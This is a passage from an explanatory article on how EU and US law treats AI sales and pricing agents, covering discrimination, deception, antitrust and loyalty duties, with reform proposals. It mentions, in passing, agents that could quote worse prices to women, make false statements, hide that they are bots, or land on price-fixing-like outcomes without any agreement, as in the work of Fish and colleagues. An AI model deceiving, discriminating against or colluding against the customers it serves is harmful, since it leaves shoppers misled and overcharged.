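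EU directives also prohibit race and sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. The ban includes apparently neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. That could include a brand character that consistently gave women worse prices, even if its deployer didn't intend it.

The United States relies on separate federal and state laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include an agent's false statements. Since 2019, California has banned bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price.

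American discrimination law has more gaps. A federal statute bars racial discrimination in contracts, but a plaintiff has to prove intent, which is difficult if the effect was accidental. Federal law bars sex discrimination in employment, housing and credit, but not in retail prices generally. California bans charging men and women different prices for similar services.

Antitrust law has trouble with pricing agents for a similar reason. A price-fixing violation generally requires an agreement between competitors, and Fish and colleagues' agents made none. But Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so firms can't assume that the software will protect them from liability.

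Loyalty is the least settled duty. The Restatement of Agency, the legal summary that Liu used, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A retailer would therefore owe a shopper loyalty only if a court found that the retailer itself had agreed to act for the shopper, and the retailer might deny that in its terms of service.

### Proposals

Legal scholars have proposed designing AI agents as fiduciaries, which would have to put their users' interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must. In 2024, Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing, but it did not become law. In 2025, the European Commission held a public consultation on a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and unfair personalisation. A rule against unfair personalisation could cover a persona that a deployer chose for a particular customer,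 but it might not cover one that gave everyone slightly worse terms.
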